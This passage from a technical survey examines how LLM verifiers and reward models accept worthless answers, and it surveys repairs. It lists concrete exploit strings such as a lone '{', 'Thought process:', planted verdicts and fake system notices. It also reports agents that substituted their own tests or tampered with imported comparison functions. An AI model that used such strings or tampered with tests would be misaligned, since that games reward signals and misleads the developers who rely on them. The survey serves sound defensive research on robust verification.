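- a model that hasn't seen the tests can still solve the task.

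The attacker then starts again on the repaired version.

The repeated search matters because closing one route often leaves another open. In a bug-fixing task, the first stage still copied the whole project folder, which let the agent substitute its own tests. The repairing model limited the copy to the file that needed fixing. The attacker then tampered with a comparison function that the tests imported from a numerical library, and later with the function that replaced it. In a final check, all three of Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded against a version that had been repaired once, and none succeeded against the repeatedly repaired version.

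Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna for the repairs on Terminal-Bench and tested the outcome with stronger models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, as percentages of all attempts.

| State of the tests | Genuine solutions | Exploits, no help | Exploits, with published examples | Exploits, with the tests' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
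| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stops most of the published exploits, but it does almost nothing against an attacker who can read the tests. Even after up to 15 rounds of repair, such an attacker succeeded in almost two thirds of its attempts. A policy in training normally can't read the tests, but it gets many more attempts than the three per task in this evaluation. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained a policy on the repaired tasks.

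The checks on each repair also made the tests somewhat easier to cheat. Without the checks, Opus 5's success rate with access to the code fell further, to 57.5%, but its rate of genuine solutions dropped from 91.2% to 71.2%. The unchecked tests were harder to cheat partly because they were harder to pass at all, the same weakness that rule-based verifiers have in mathematics.

### A verdict from one hidden state

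As a discriminative verifier processes its prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the text so far. The hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the verdict, which is the first word the verifier outputs.

Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own list of weights. To score a word, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state h by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. These scores are the logits from which Li and colleagues read the verdict:

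F = z(No) − z(Yes) = (w_No − w_Yes) · h + b

Here z is a word's logit, w is its list of weights, and b is a constant. A negative F means yes.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, w_No − w_Yes is (0.5, 0.5), and b is zero. A wrong answer that produces the state (2, 1) gets F = 1.5, so the judge rejects it. If a string changes the state to (−2, 1), then F = −0.5 and the judge accepts. The string only has to move the hidden state far enough in the direction that favours "yes", and doesn't have to resemble a right answer in any way a person would recognise.

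Li and colleagues looked at how successful strings changed the hidden states of three models. Most of the changes lay along a few shared directions that pointed towards "yes". They pointed towards "yes" almost by definition, since a string that didn't lower F couldn't have flipped the verdict. The small number of directions is more informative, because it suggests that many different strings work in a similar way. Li and colleagues caution that they examined only successful strings, so the analysis describes the flips and doesn't establish their cause.

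A generative verifier also produces its final yes or no from a hidden state, but that state reflects the verifier's own written reasoning as well as the prompt. An answer can therefore influence the verdict indirectly, by leading the verifier to write something false. This can't happen when a verifier outputs a label directly. The usual preference reward model doesn't write out reasoning either, but it outputs a score instead of a yes or no.

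Restricting a judge to a direct label is not enough to make it robust. When Zhao and colleagues tested their ten trivial strings, Llama-3-70B and Master-RM both answered only YES or NO, yet Llama-3-70B accepted most of the worthless answers and Master-RM almost none.

### Thirteen kinds of worthless answer

Huang and colleagues tested 14 generative and two discriminative judges on 471 problems, using one example of each of their 13 types of worthless answer. The table gives the percentage of these answers that each judge accepted, first averaged across all 13 types and then separately for six of them. A "bare assertion" claims that the answer is correct, often on the model's own authority, and a "claimed check" adds an empty explanation. "Markup" puts such a claim into web or document formatting, and a "planted verdict" imitates the judge's own decision.

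| Judge | Average of 13 | Lone symbol | Claimed check | Planted verdict | Gibberish | Bare assertion | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General models, generative* | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.2 | 3.4 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
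| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| *Maths models, generative* | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7 | 44.4 | 77.9 | 22.7 | 5.5 | 20.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.8 | 29.7 | 61.6 | 35.2 | 9.8 | 30.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0 | 18.9 | 37.8 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| *Reasoning models, generative* | | | | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3 | 23.6 | 25.5 | 5.3 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 13.6 |
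| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.6 | 22.7 | 42.9 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| *Trained verifiers, generative* | | | | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 18.8 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 15.5 |
| General-Verifier | 7.7 | 5.9 | 28.5 | 3.6 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 7.2 |
| *Trained verifiers, discriminative* | | | | | | | |
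| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two xVerify models are the most robust by a clear margin. Neither accepted any of the 13 types more than 1.1% of the time (five cases out of 471).

Five of the generative verifiers accepted fewer than 3% of the worthless answers on average, so Huang and colleagues' description of them all as highly vulnerable is too strong if we go by the averages. But each of the five had at least one weak spot, and in training such weak spots matter more than the averages. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 10.0% of answers that imitated a system instruction, a type not shown in the table.

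An output from R1-Distill-Verifier shows how written reasoning can go wrong. The problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy submitted only a single symbol such as "{". The verifier filled in the missing answer from the reference, so it ended up comparing the reference with itself. It wrote that the submitted answer was a set containing only 0.3 and that such a set is equivalent to the number, and it accepted the answer.

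### Is the direct label the reason?

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for xVerify's resistance. It writes no reasoning, so an attacker has no intermediate text to steer. Training it only to separate right answers from wrong ones may also teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the wording. They advise developers who need a judge model during training to prefer a discriminative one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict's form, because the judges also differ in base model, size and training data. xVerify's training data came from many different models and included human checks. R1-Distill-Verifier was trained on about 20,000 judgements that its own base model made on answers to 1,000 problems. Huang and colleagues kept only the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. General-Verifier started from a small maths model, and the maths models in the table do much worse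 than general models of the same size. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, because the smallest judge in the table is the most robust.

Zhao and colleagues' results point towards the second reason. Their general-purpose models wrote no reasoning either, and most did badly. The verifiers that did well with a direct label had all received specialised training. This doesn't rule out a benefit from the direct label, but it suggests that training is at least as important.

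Huang and colleagues also ran training with a hybrid verifier that used xVerify-3B-Ia as its model component. At the checkpoints they list, the training reward never exceeded GPT-4o's assessment by more than 0.004, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 6.9 at step 50 to 21.7 at step 550. The run did not collapse like the one with R1-Distill-Verifier. GPT-4o is an imperfect standard because it also accepts some worthless answers, but the rising benchmark score also suggests that the policy was still solving problems.

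This is encouraging but weak evidence for the direct label. It comes from one run, which ended only about 100 steps past the point at which the policy had begun to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier. More importantly, training with the small generative model in the original hybrid also showed no reward hacking, even though that model accepted a lone symbol on 23.6% of problems in the probes. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit it. The policy trained with xVerify may also have been too weak, although xVerify's much lower rates in the probes make it more likely that it really is harder to exploit.

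A robust reward doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy, either. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based verifier, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Evidence from tasks without reference answers is less favourable to direct labels. In a study by Liu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, policies learned to exploit judges that gave no written reasoning at every size tested. Policies trained on judges that did write out their reasoning scored well even with the stronger judge used as the standard, but partly because their outputs fooled that judge too. Huang and colleagues' advice may therefore not apply when the judge has no reference answer.

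### The same model with and without reasoning

A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only how it reaches its verdict. Zhao and colleagues came close to this with four general-purpose models and their ten trivial strings. In one condition, each model answered YES or NO directly. In the other, it reasoned step by step before each of five verdicts, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the average FPR for the direct verdict first, then for reasoning with voting. The AIME figures with reasoning for the two Llama models, and their overall averages, are calculated from the published rates for each string.

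| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
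| Average | 66.8 → 50.9 | 12.6 → 40.4 | 80.6 → 69.4 | 76.9 → 41.5 |

Whether written reasoning helped or hurt depended on which of the four models was judging. Reasoning and voting lowered the average rate of accepting worthless answers for three of them, but more than tripled it for Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, that model went from accepting about one worthless answer in eight to seven in eight.

Zhao and colleagues changed the reasoning and the number of votes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Voting helps when a judge makes occasional, unrelated mistakes. If each of five independent votes has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a string, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time, but if the chance is 80%, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time. Voting can therefore make a judge's tendency more extreme, which may explain some of the very high and very low rates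 in the table.

### A judge that solves the problem itself

These results may arise because the judge sometimes ignores the submitted answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 occasionally solved the problem and then compared its own solution with the reference. If that solution is right, it matches the reference and the judge accepts the submission, whatever the policy wrote. They propose that this explains the high false positive rates of the largest Qwen models, which are better at solving the problems.

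The rates with written reasoning fit the hypothesis that a judge accepts worthless answers mainly when it can solve the problem. All four models were fooled most often on school arithmetic, less often on high-school competition problems, and least often on AIME, the hardest of the three. On each dataset, the larger model of each family was fooled more often than the smaller one. With direct verdicts, only Qwen2.5-72B shows the same steady decline from easy to hard problems.

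The hypothesis doesn't fully explain why Llama-3-70B accepted 57.4% of worthless answers on AIME with reasoning, because it is very unlikely to have solved that many of the problems. It may have worked backwards from the reference answer, as R1-Distill-Verifier did with the single symbol. Researchers could check this by having each judge solve the problems without the reference, then comparing its false positives on the problems it solved and the problems it didn't.

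In another test, Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the submitted answer and the reference, so that the judge had nothing to solve. The judges gave direct verdicts both with and without the question.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B: with question | Qwen2.5-72B: without | Qwen2.5-7B: with question | Qwen2.5-7B: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
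| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

When the question was removed from the prompt, the 72B model's false positives almost disappeared on the maths datasets. Zhao and colleagues regard this as partial support for their hypothesis. The support is only partial because removing the question also shortens the prompt and puts the worthless answer right next to the reference, which may make the mismatch harder to overlook.

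The NaturalReasoning dataset is an important exception. The 72B model still accepted half of the worthless answers there without seeing the question, so it can't have been solving the problems. Something else must explain this, perhaps something related to the dataset's longer, open-ended reference answers.

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question when a judge checks mathematics. They advise caution in other domains, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The question can also help in mathematics, for example when a verifier has to match 45° with π/4 and knows that the problem asks for an angle. Zhao and colleagues report only false positives for the shorter prompt, so it is unclear how many correct answers it would cause a judge to reject.

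The wording of the prompt may also explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of Zhao and colleagues' strings but only 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' worthless answers. When Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, they showed the question to the trained verifiers but not to the general models, which they told to reject nonsensical answers. If they used the same prompts to test the worthless answers, which they don't specify, the general models had an easier test than xVerify and General-Verifier. That would make xVerify's lead over the general models more impressive, and the difference in prompts would partly explain why General-Verifier did worse than they did.

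## Training objective, base model and size as causes of the differences

Every verifier starts as a base model, which developers then train on examples of judgements. If those examples determine how well the verifier rejects worthless answers, developers could make a robust one from almost any base model, but if the base model determines this, good examples can't make up for a poor choice. A few published comparisons hold one of these factors fixed while changing another, but almost all of them change more than one factor.

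### How developers trained the verifiers

| Verifier | Base model | Source of the labels | What it learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | YES or NO |
| xVerify | models with 0.5B and 3B parameters | GPT-4o and human annotators | "Correct" or "Incorrect" |
| General-Verifier | a 1.5B maths model | Gemini 2.0 | reasoning, then a verdict |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GPT-4o | reasoning, then a verdict |

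Omni-Judge started from Llama-3 8B and learned to write its short report.

Multi-sub RM learned from about 160,000 examples. Each one contains a question, a reference answer, an answer from a policy, and the 72B model's verdict on that answer. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, which makes the target text more probable given the rest of the example. Zhao and colleagues, who reused this recipe for Master-RM, write the loss (the quantity that training reduces) as

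L = −Σ log P(y | q, o, a*)

where q is the question, o the policy's answer, a* the reference and y the label. If the judge gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the example adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30.

Fine-tuning a generative verifier normally uses the same formula, with y as the whole written judgement. In a judgement of 300 tokens, the verdict may be a single token, and the other 299 terms train the verifier to reproduce the reasoning. These verifiers therefore differ mainly in the text they learn to produce, and much less in the mathematical objective.

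Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns from its own best outputs. They took 1,000 problems, had a strong 32B reasoning model write eight answers to each, and asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the reference. The small base model then judged each answer eight times, which would make 64,000 judgements. They discarded duplicates and judgements that disagreed with GPT-4o, leaving about 20,000 for training. They wanted a verifier that reasons more briefly, because the base model tended to overthink simple cases.

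### Two pairs with opposite results

Two of these verifiers can be compared with the models they started from.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → Multi-sub RM* | | |
| Average FPR on ten trivial strings | 12.6% | 1.1% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → R1-Distill-Verifier* | | |
| Accepts a lone "{" | 13% | 63% |
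| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |
| Accuracy on a policy's ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Fine-tuning made both judges more accurate on ordinary answers, but it made one much harder to fool with worthless answers and the other much easier. The first pair comes from Zhao and colleagues and the second from Lyu and colleagues, who measured accuracy on 1,000 answers, half of them correct.

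The result for Multi-sub RM is the more solid of the two because a second team found the same thing. Li and colleagues tested the ten trivial strings and found that Qwen2.5-7B was fooled by at least one of them on 13.8% to 93.0% of prompts, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 0.7% for Multi-sub RM. Both models answer with a single word, so the dispute over how to read a verdict doesn't affect them.

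The two models received different prompts in the first study, but both prompts include the question and the instruction to reject unclear solutions. The difference in wording seems unlikely to have caused an elevenfold drop, although nobody has ruled it out by giving both models the same prompt.

The prompts are a much more serious problem in the second pair. Lyu and colleagues left the question out of the base model's prompt and told the model to reject nonsensical answers. They gave R1-Distill-Verifier the question and asked it to explain its decision step by step, without that instruction. Leaving out the question and adding the instruction probably both favoured the base model. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accepted fewer worthless answers when Zhao and colleagues removed the question, so some of the increase from 13% to 63% could come from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning.

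The lone "{" is also an extreme case. Across the 13 types of worthless answer that Huang and colleagues tried, the average rate rose from 12.3% before fine-tuning to 18.8% after. It rose for eleven types and fell for two. The rate for fake system notices rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, while the rate for gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. If Huang and colleagues kept the prompts from their accuracy tests, these figures have the same problem. Still, a prompt that favoured the base model can't explain why the fine-tuned verifier did better on gibberish. The fine-tuning seems to have changed which worthless answers work, as well as how many.

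Two looser comparisons suggest that R1-Distill-Verifier is the exception. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Llama-3-8B had an average FPR of 76.9%, while Omni-Judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, averaged 14.3%. In Huang and colleagues' test, General-Verifier accepted 7.7% of worthless answers, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths model the same size as General-Verifier's base model, accepted 23.7%. The prompts differ here too. General-Verifier also writes out its reasoning, so learning to do so can't fully explain R1-Distill-Verifier's weakness.

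### What the training data could explain

Multi-sub RM was trained on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts 66.8% of the trivial strings, yet it accepts only 1.1% of them. The likely reason is that Qwen2.5-72B was almost never given such a string to label. The small policy of Lyu and colleagues produced worthless answers of the known types only 19 times in 174,760 responses. At that rate, 160,000 training examples would include about 17 of them, and the 72B model might have labelled 12 of those incorrectly. It is right about 94% of the time on ordinary answers, so Multi-sub RM was trained on many correct verdicts and very few that reflected the 72B model's weakness on trivial strings.

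This explains why the weakness wasn't passed on, but not why Multi-sub RM became more robust than its own base model. Perhaps training on many ordinary wrong answers labeled NO teaches a judge to always compare the answer with the reference. A judge that does this will also reject a blank answer, even if it has never seen one.

R1-Distill-Verifier learned from judgements written by its own base model, and the only check was whether the final verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. A judgement could therefore reach the right verdict by bad reasoning and still end up in the training data. Suppose the base model sometimes copies the reference answer when it can't make out the submitted one. If the submitted answer is right, copying leads to the right verdict and the judgement passes the check. Wrong answers are usually readable, so copying would rarely produce a wrong verdict for the check to filter out.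 Training on such judgements could explain the verifier's mistake with the lone symbol, where it filled in 0.3 from the reference. Huang and colleagues don't report how often this copying occurred in the training data.

The balance of acceptances and rejections in the training set may also have mattered. Acceptances may have been more common, because the answers came from a strong model that probably solved most of the problems. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't give the proportion. The set was also narrow, with 20,000 judgements on only 1,000 problems.

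Another possible cause is missing verdicts. Lyu and colleagues stop the judge after 2,048 tokens and count an output without a readable verdict as a rejection. A base model that overthinks will sometimes reach the limit before giving a verdict, which makes it look more robust than it is. Fine-tuning it to be brief would then raise its acceptance of both right and worthless answers. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct DeepScaleR answers it accepted rose from 77.4% to 89.2%. But the base model's accuracy of 93.3% in Lyu and colleagues' test means it accepted at least 86.6% of the right answers there, so missing verdicts can have affected at most about 13% of them. That is too few to explain a rise of 50 points unless a lone "{" causes far more overthinking than a normal answer.

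### Base models in the append test

Li and colleagues ran an append test on eight judges with different base models. For each wrong answer, they took the reference answer to another problem, put it into one of six ordinary sentences (such as one that announces a final answer), and added one of the strings they had found to the end. They skipped any string that contained the right answer. The false positive rate (FPR) below is the share of prompts on which the judge accepted the wrong answer with at least one string.

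| Judge | Strings tried | Prompts | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama family* | | | |
| Omni-Judge | about 830 | 1,200 | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 344 to 531 | 200 | 27.5% |
| *Qwen family* | | | |
| Qwen3-30B | about 830 | 200 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 344 to 531 | 200 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 344 to 531 | 200 | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | about 830 | 200 | 0.0% |
| Master-RM (7B) | about 830 | 200 | 0.0% |
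| *Gemma family* | | | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 344 to 531 | 200 | 8.0% |

The judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers without an added string, so the strings caused nearly all of the errors made when one was added. Li and colleagues conclude that judges built on Llama are vulnerable, while those built on Qwen and Gemma are mostly robust.

The table supports this only weakly. Llama-3.2-3B failed on 55 of 200 prompts and Qwen3-30B on 46, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qwen3-30B was also tested on more strings, which can only raise its failure rate. Omni-Judge is therefore the only Llama judge that clearly stands out, and it differs from the others in training and report format as well as base model.

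The two Llama-based judges are also most vulnerable on different benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B was fooled on 62% of AIME prompts but only 2% of GSM8K prompts. Omni-Judge did worst on GSM8K, where it was fooled on 73.7% of prompts, compared with 47.7% on AIME. If a weakness inherited from Llama caused both results, they would probably be more similar.

The clearest comparison in the table is again between Qwen2.5-7B and the two verifiers that started from it, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM. Both verifiers were tested on more strings than Qwen2.5-7B but made no errors, while Qwen2.5-7B made seven. With 200 prompts, zero errors is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2%, so the advantage is probably real but may be small.

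### Differences within a model family

The replacement test lets us compare base models more fairly, because Li and colleagues tested all six general models on the same ten trivial strings. On average across the four datasets, at least one string fooled Qwen3-4B on 89% of prompts and Qwen3-30B on 86%, but Qwen2.5-7B on only 50%. The two Llama models (61% and 72%) and the Gemma model (68%) fell in between. The most and least robust of the six were both Qwen models, so a developer could not have chosen between them by model family.

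Two newer models from the same developer, Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.8-27B, differ even more. Lyu and colleagues tested both 2026 models with the same prompt and settings. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B never did. The most successful of the 14 strings fooled Qwen3.8-27B on only 1.5% of problems.

Further training before a model becomes a judge can greatly affect its robustness. In Huang and colleagues' probes, the maths versions of Qwen2.5 accepted roughly four to ten times as many worthless answers as the general versions of the same size. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available, because the models come from the same family and none had been trained as a verifier. It suggests that specialising a model in mathematics makes it a less robust judge of mathematics. A maths model has mostly learned to produce solutions and may keep doing so when it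 should be comparing two answers, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The result also helps to explain the FPRs of the reasoning models that DeepSeek derived from Qwen models. DeepSeek made the 1.5B and 7B models from Qwen2.5-Math and the 14B and 32B models from general Qwen2.5 models. The average FPR drops from 8.6% at 7B to 1.6% at 14B, but the base model also changes between those sizes, so the drop may not be due to size alone.

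### What filtering the strings reveals

When Li and colleagues removed strings that imitate chat formatting or suggest a verdict, Omni-Judge's FPR fell to 1.4%, while Qwen3-30B's stayed at 94.5%. This filter helps identify which kind of string causes false positives, but developers couldn't use it as a defence because it removes words such as "answer" and "yes", which honest solutions often contain. Li and colleagues also tried a more practical method on Qwen3-30B, removing only the special markers from each submission and tidying up the spaces. The model's FPR was 96% without this cleaning and 97% with it.

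A single common English word followed by a comma, submitted as the entire answer, fooled Qwen3-30B on 65% of AIME prompts, 85% of MATH prompts, 87% of GSM8K prompts and 50% of multi-subject prompts. The model accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers in the same test, so it was not simply broken. Multi-sub RM's rate was already low, and the filter reduced it only from 1.5% to 1.2%.

Omni-Judge's results may reflect both its base model and its training. Ordinary phrases fool Llama-3-8B very easily but Omni-Judge much less, which suggests that training on students' answers removed most of that weakness. Those answers would hardly ever have contained Llama's chat markers, so the training would have done little to change how the model responds to them, and a weakness in the base model could survive.

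The filtering test can't confirm this, because Li and colleagues filtered only strings found on model families other than the judge's own. Omni-Judge was tested on strings from Qwen and Gemma models, and Qwen3-30B on strings from Llama and Gemma models. Omni-Judge's test therefore left out the strings found on Llama models, which had fooled it on 99.1% of prompts. About half of those 265 strings were short fragments without special markers, and Li and colleagues don't report how well these worked by themselves. If they worked often, Omni-Judge would also be vulnerable to ordinary text, and cleaning the input would protect it less than the 1.4% suggests.

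### Size

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on their ten trivial strings and found that the FPR neither rises nor falls steadily with size. The table below gives their exact averages for 7B and 72B and describes the results for the other sizes in words. Agreement with GPT-4o is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column gives the averages from Huang and colleagues' 13 types of worthless answer.

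| Size | FPR, ten trivial strings | Agreement with GPT-4o | FPR, 13 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | lowest | 0.10 | not tested |
| 1.5B | high | 0.83 | 6.2% |
| 3B | high | 0.81 | not tested |
| 7B | 12.6% | 0.85 | 3.7% |
| 14B | low | 0.92 | 2.2% |
| 32B | higher again | 0.90 | 2.6% |
| 72B | 66.8% | 0.89 | 1.2% |

The 0.5B model's low rate has no practical use. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 55%, hardly better than guessing, and a judge that outputs NO for nearly every answer will reject worthless answers along with good ones.

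Zhao and colleagues offer a preliminary hypothesis that models of different sizes judge answers differently. The smallest mostly detects that two texts look different, and outputs NO. Models with 1.5B to 3B parameters detect loose similarities of meaning but can't check them properly, so they output YES too often. Models with 7B to 14B compare the two answers more carefully. The largest sometimes solve the problem themselves. On this basis, they recommend medium-sized judges.

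In Huang and colleagues' tests, however, the 72B model was the most robust of the five sizes. The likely reason is again the prompt, which may have left out the question. The rise in errors at the largest sizes may therefore occur mainly when the judge sees a problem it can solve. The 72B model's errors on NaturalReasoning don't fit this explanation, because they persisted without the question.

Other families show no common pattern. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B were almost equally bad. Qwen3-30B is hard to compare by size because it is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

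Size matters much less among well-trained verifiers. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM in two sizes on the same data, and the 7B version had an average FPR of 0.1%, compared with 0.8% for the 32B version. The 0.5B version of xVerify accepted 0.1% of Huang and colleagues' worthless answers, and the 3B version accepted 0.4%. The larger model did slightly worse in both cases, but these differences are much smaller than the gap between either version and a general model not trained as a verifier.

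### How much depends on the prompt

Qwen2.5-7B's results vary so much between studies that its robustness is hard to describe without naming the prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it accepted "Thought process:" on 3.9% to 24.2% of problems, depending on the dataset. In Lyu and colleagues' test, which used a different prompt, it accepted the same string on 86%. That prompt told the judge to reject nonsense. It also left out the question, which should have helped according to Zhao and colleagues. The maths problems and the limit on output length differed too, so the wording of the prompt may not explain the whole gap, but leaving out the question clearly does not guarantee robustness.

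The choice of string can be similarly misleading. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a lone "{" on 69% of problems in Lyu and colleagues' test, but only 8.3% of lone symbols in Huang and colleagues' test, which used the same 471 problems. The second figure averages several randomly drawn symbols, so it can hide one that works most of the time. Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's acceptance rate could differ from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points.

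General-Verifier is prompted not to solve the question and only to check whether the two answers are equivalent, but Li and colleagues observed it inventing answers for solutions that contained none. The version of the prompt they print may contribute to this, because it opens with a request to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, which is how people normally ask a model to solve a maths problem.

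Songze Li and colleagues, who published RobustJudge in 2025 as a framework for testing judges under a range of attacks and defences, also found that robustness depends heavily on both the judge model and the prompt template. Optimising the template automatically made judges harder to fool, and JudgeLM-13B, an open model fine-tuned for judging, resisted attacks well. Many of the attacks were deliberately designed, so we can't infer from the results how the same judges would respond to a blank answer or a lone "{". But because the template affects robustness, it is risky to attribute a difference between two models to their training if they were tested with different prompts.

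### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test whether the fine-tuning or the prompt causes these differences without training any models. They could run Qwen2.5-7B and Multi-sub RM on both of their prompts, and do the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Verifier. This would require only eight combinations of judge and prompt, using public models and published strings. If R1-Distill-Verifier still accepts a lone "{" far more often than its base model when both receive the same prompt, the fine-tuning is the cause. If the gap disappears, one of the best-known examples of training that makes a verifier less robust would be mostly an effect of the prompt.

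Researchers would have to train new verifiers to separate the remaining causes. They could take Qwen and Llama models in two sizes each and make three versions of every model: one without further training, one trained to output only the label, and one trained to write reasoning before the same label. The trained versions would all use the same questions, answers and labels. Testing the resulting twelve judges with and without the question would give 24 conditions. Each of the eight trained versions would need several training runs, because a single run can turn out unusually well or badly.

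The reasoning for the third version should come from one outside model. If each base model wrote its own, as in R1-Distill-Verifier's recipe, differences between the base models would enter the training data. Another version trained on self-written reasoning could test whether that recipe is especially harmful. The share of right answers in the training data should also be the same throughout, since a judge trained mostly on acceptances may simply learn to accept.

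Researchers should use the same fixed strings on every judge, in both replacement and append tests, and report results for each string separately. They should also search for new strings on each judge, because a fixed list favours judges that happen to resist it. They should report the share of correct answers that each judge accepts and the share of its outputs without a readable verdict. Otherwise, a judge that rejects everything or never finishes its reasoning would look the most robust.

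## Reward models that score preferences

Unlike most verifiers, a preference reward model has no reference answer to compare a response with. Many of its weaknesses come from how developers train it.

### What the pairwise loss fixes

The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference between two scores into a probability. Let r(x, y) be the score that the reward model gives answer y to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l is then

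P = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer the person preferred (the winner) and y_l the other one (the loser). The table works through four cases.

| Score of preferred answer | Score of other answer | Difference | Probability | Loss |
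|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 103.1 | 101.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's. The last row has the same loss as the first because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. An answer that scores 3.1 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2.0 on another.

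If a page of gibberish appears nowhere in a reward model's training data, the score it gets doesn't affect the training loss. A model that scores it at −30 has the same loss as one that scores it at +30, as long as their other scores match. The score isn't completely arbitrary in practice, since the same weights compute every score and the model extrapolates from the answers in its training data. But the loss doesn't correct a bad extrapolation. People compare answers that a language model might plausibly write, so the data contains few examples of really strange text.

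### What a reference answer adds

Neither preference reward models nor verifiers are trained on every kind of strange text. But a verifier can learn a simple rule, "accept the answer if it matches the reference", that gives the right verdict on any text, including text unlike its training data. Preference reward models have no comparably simple rule to learn, because what makes an answer good changes from prompt to prompt.

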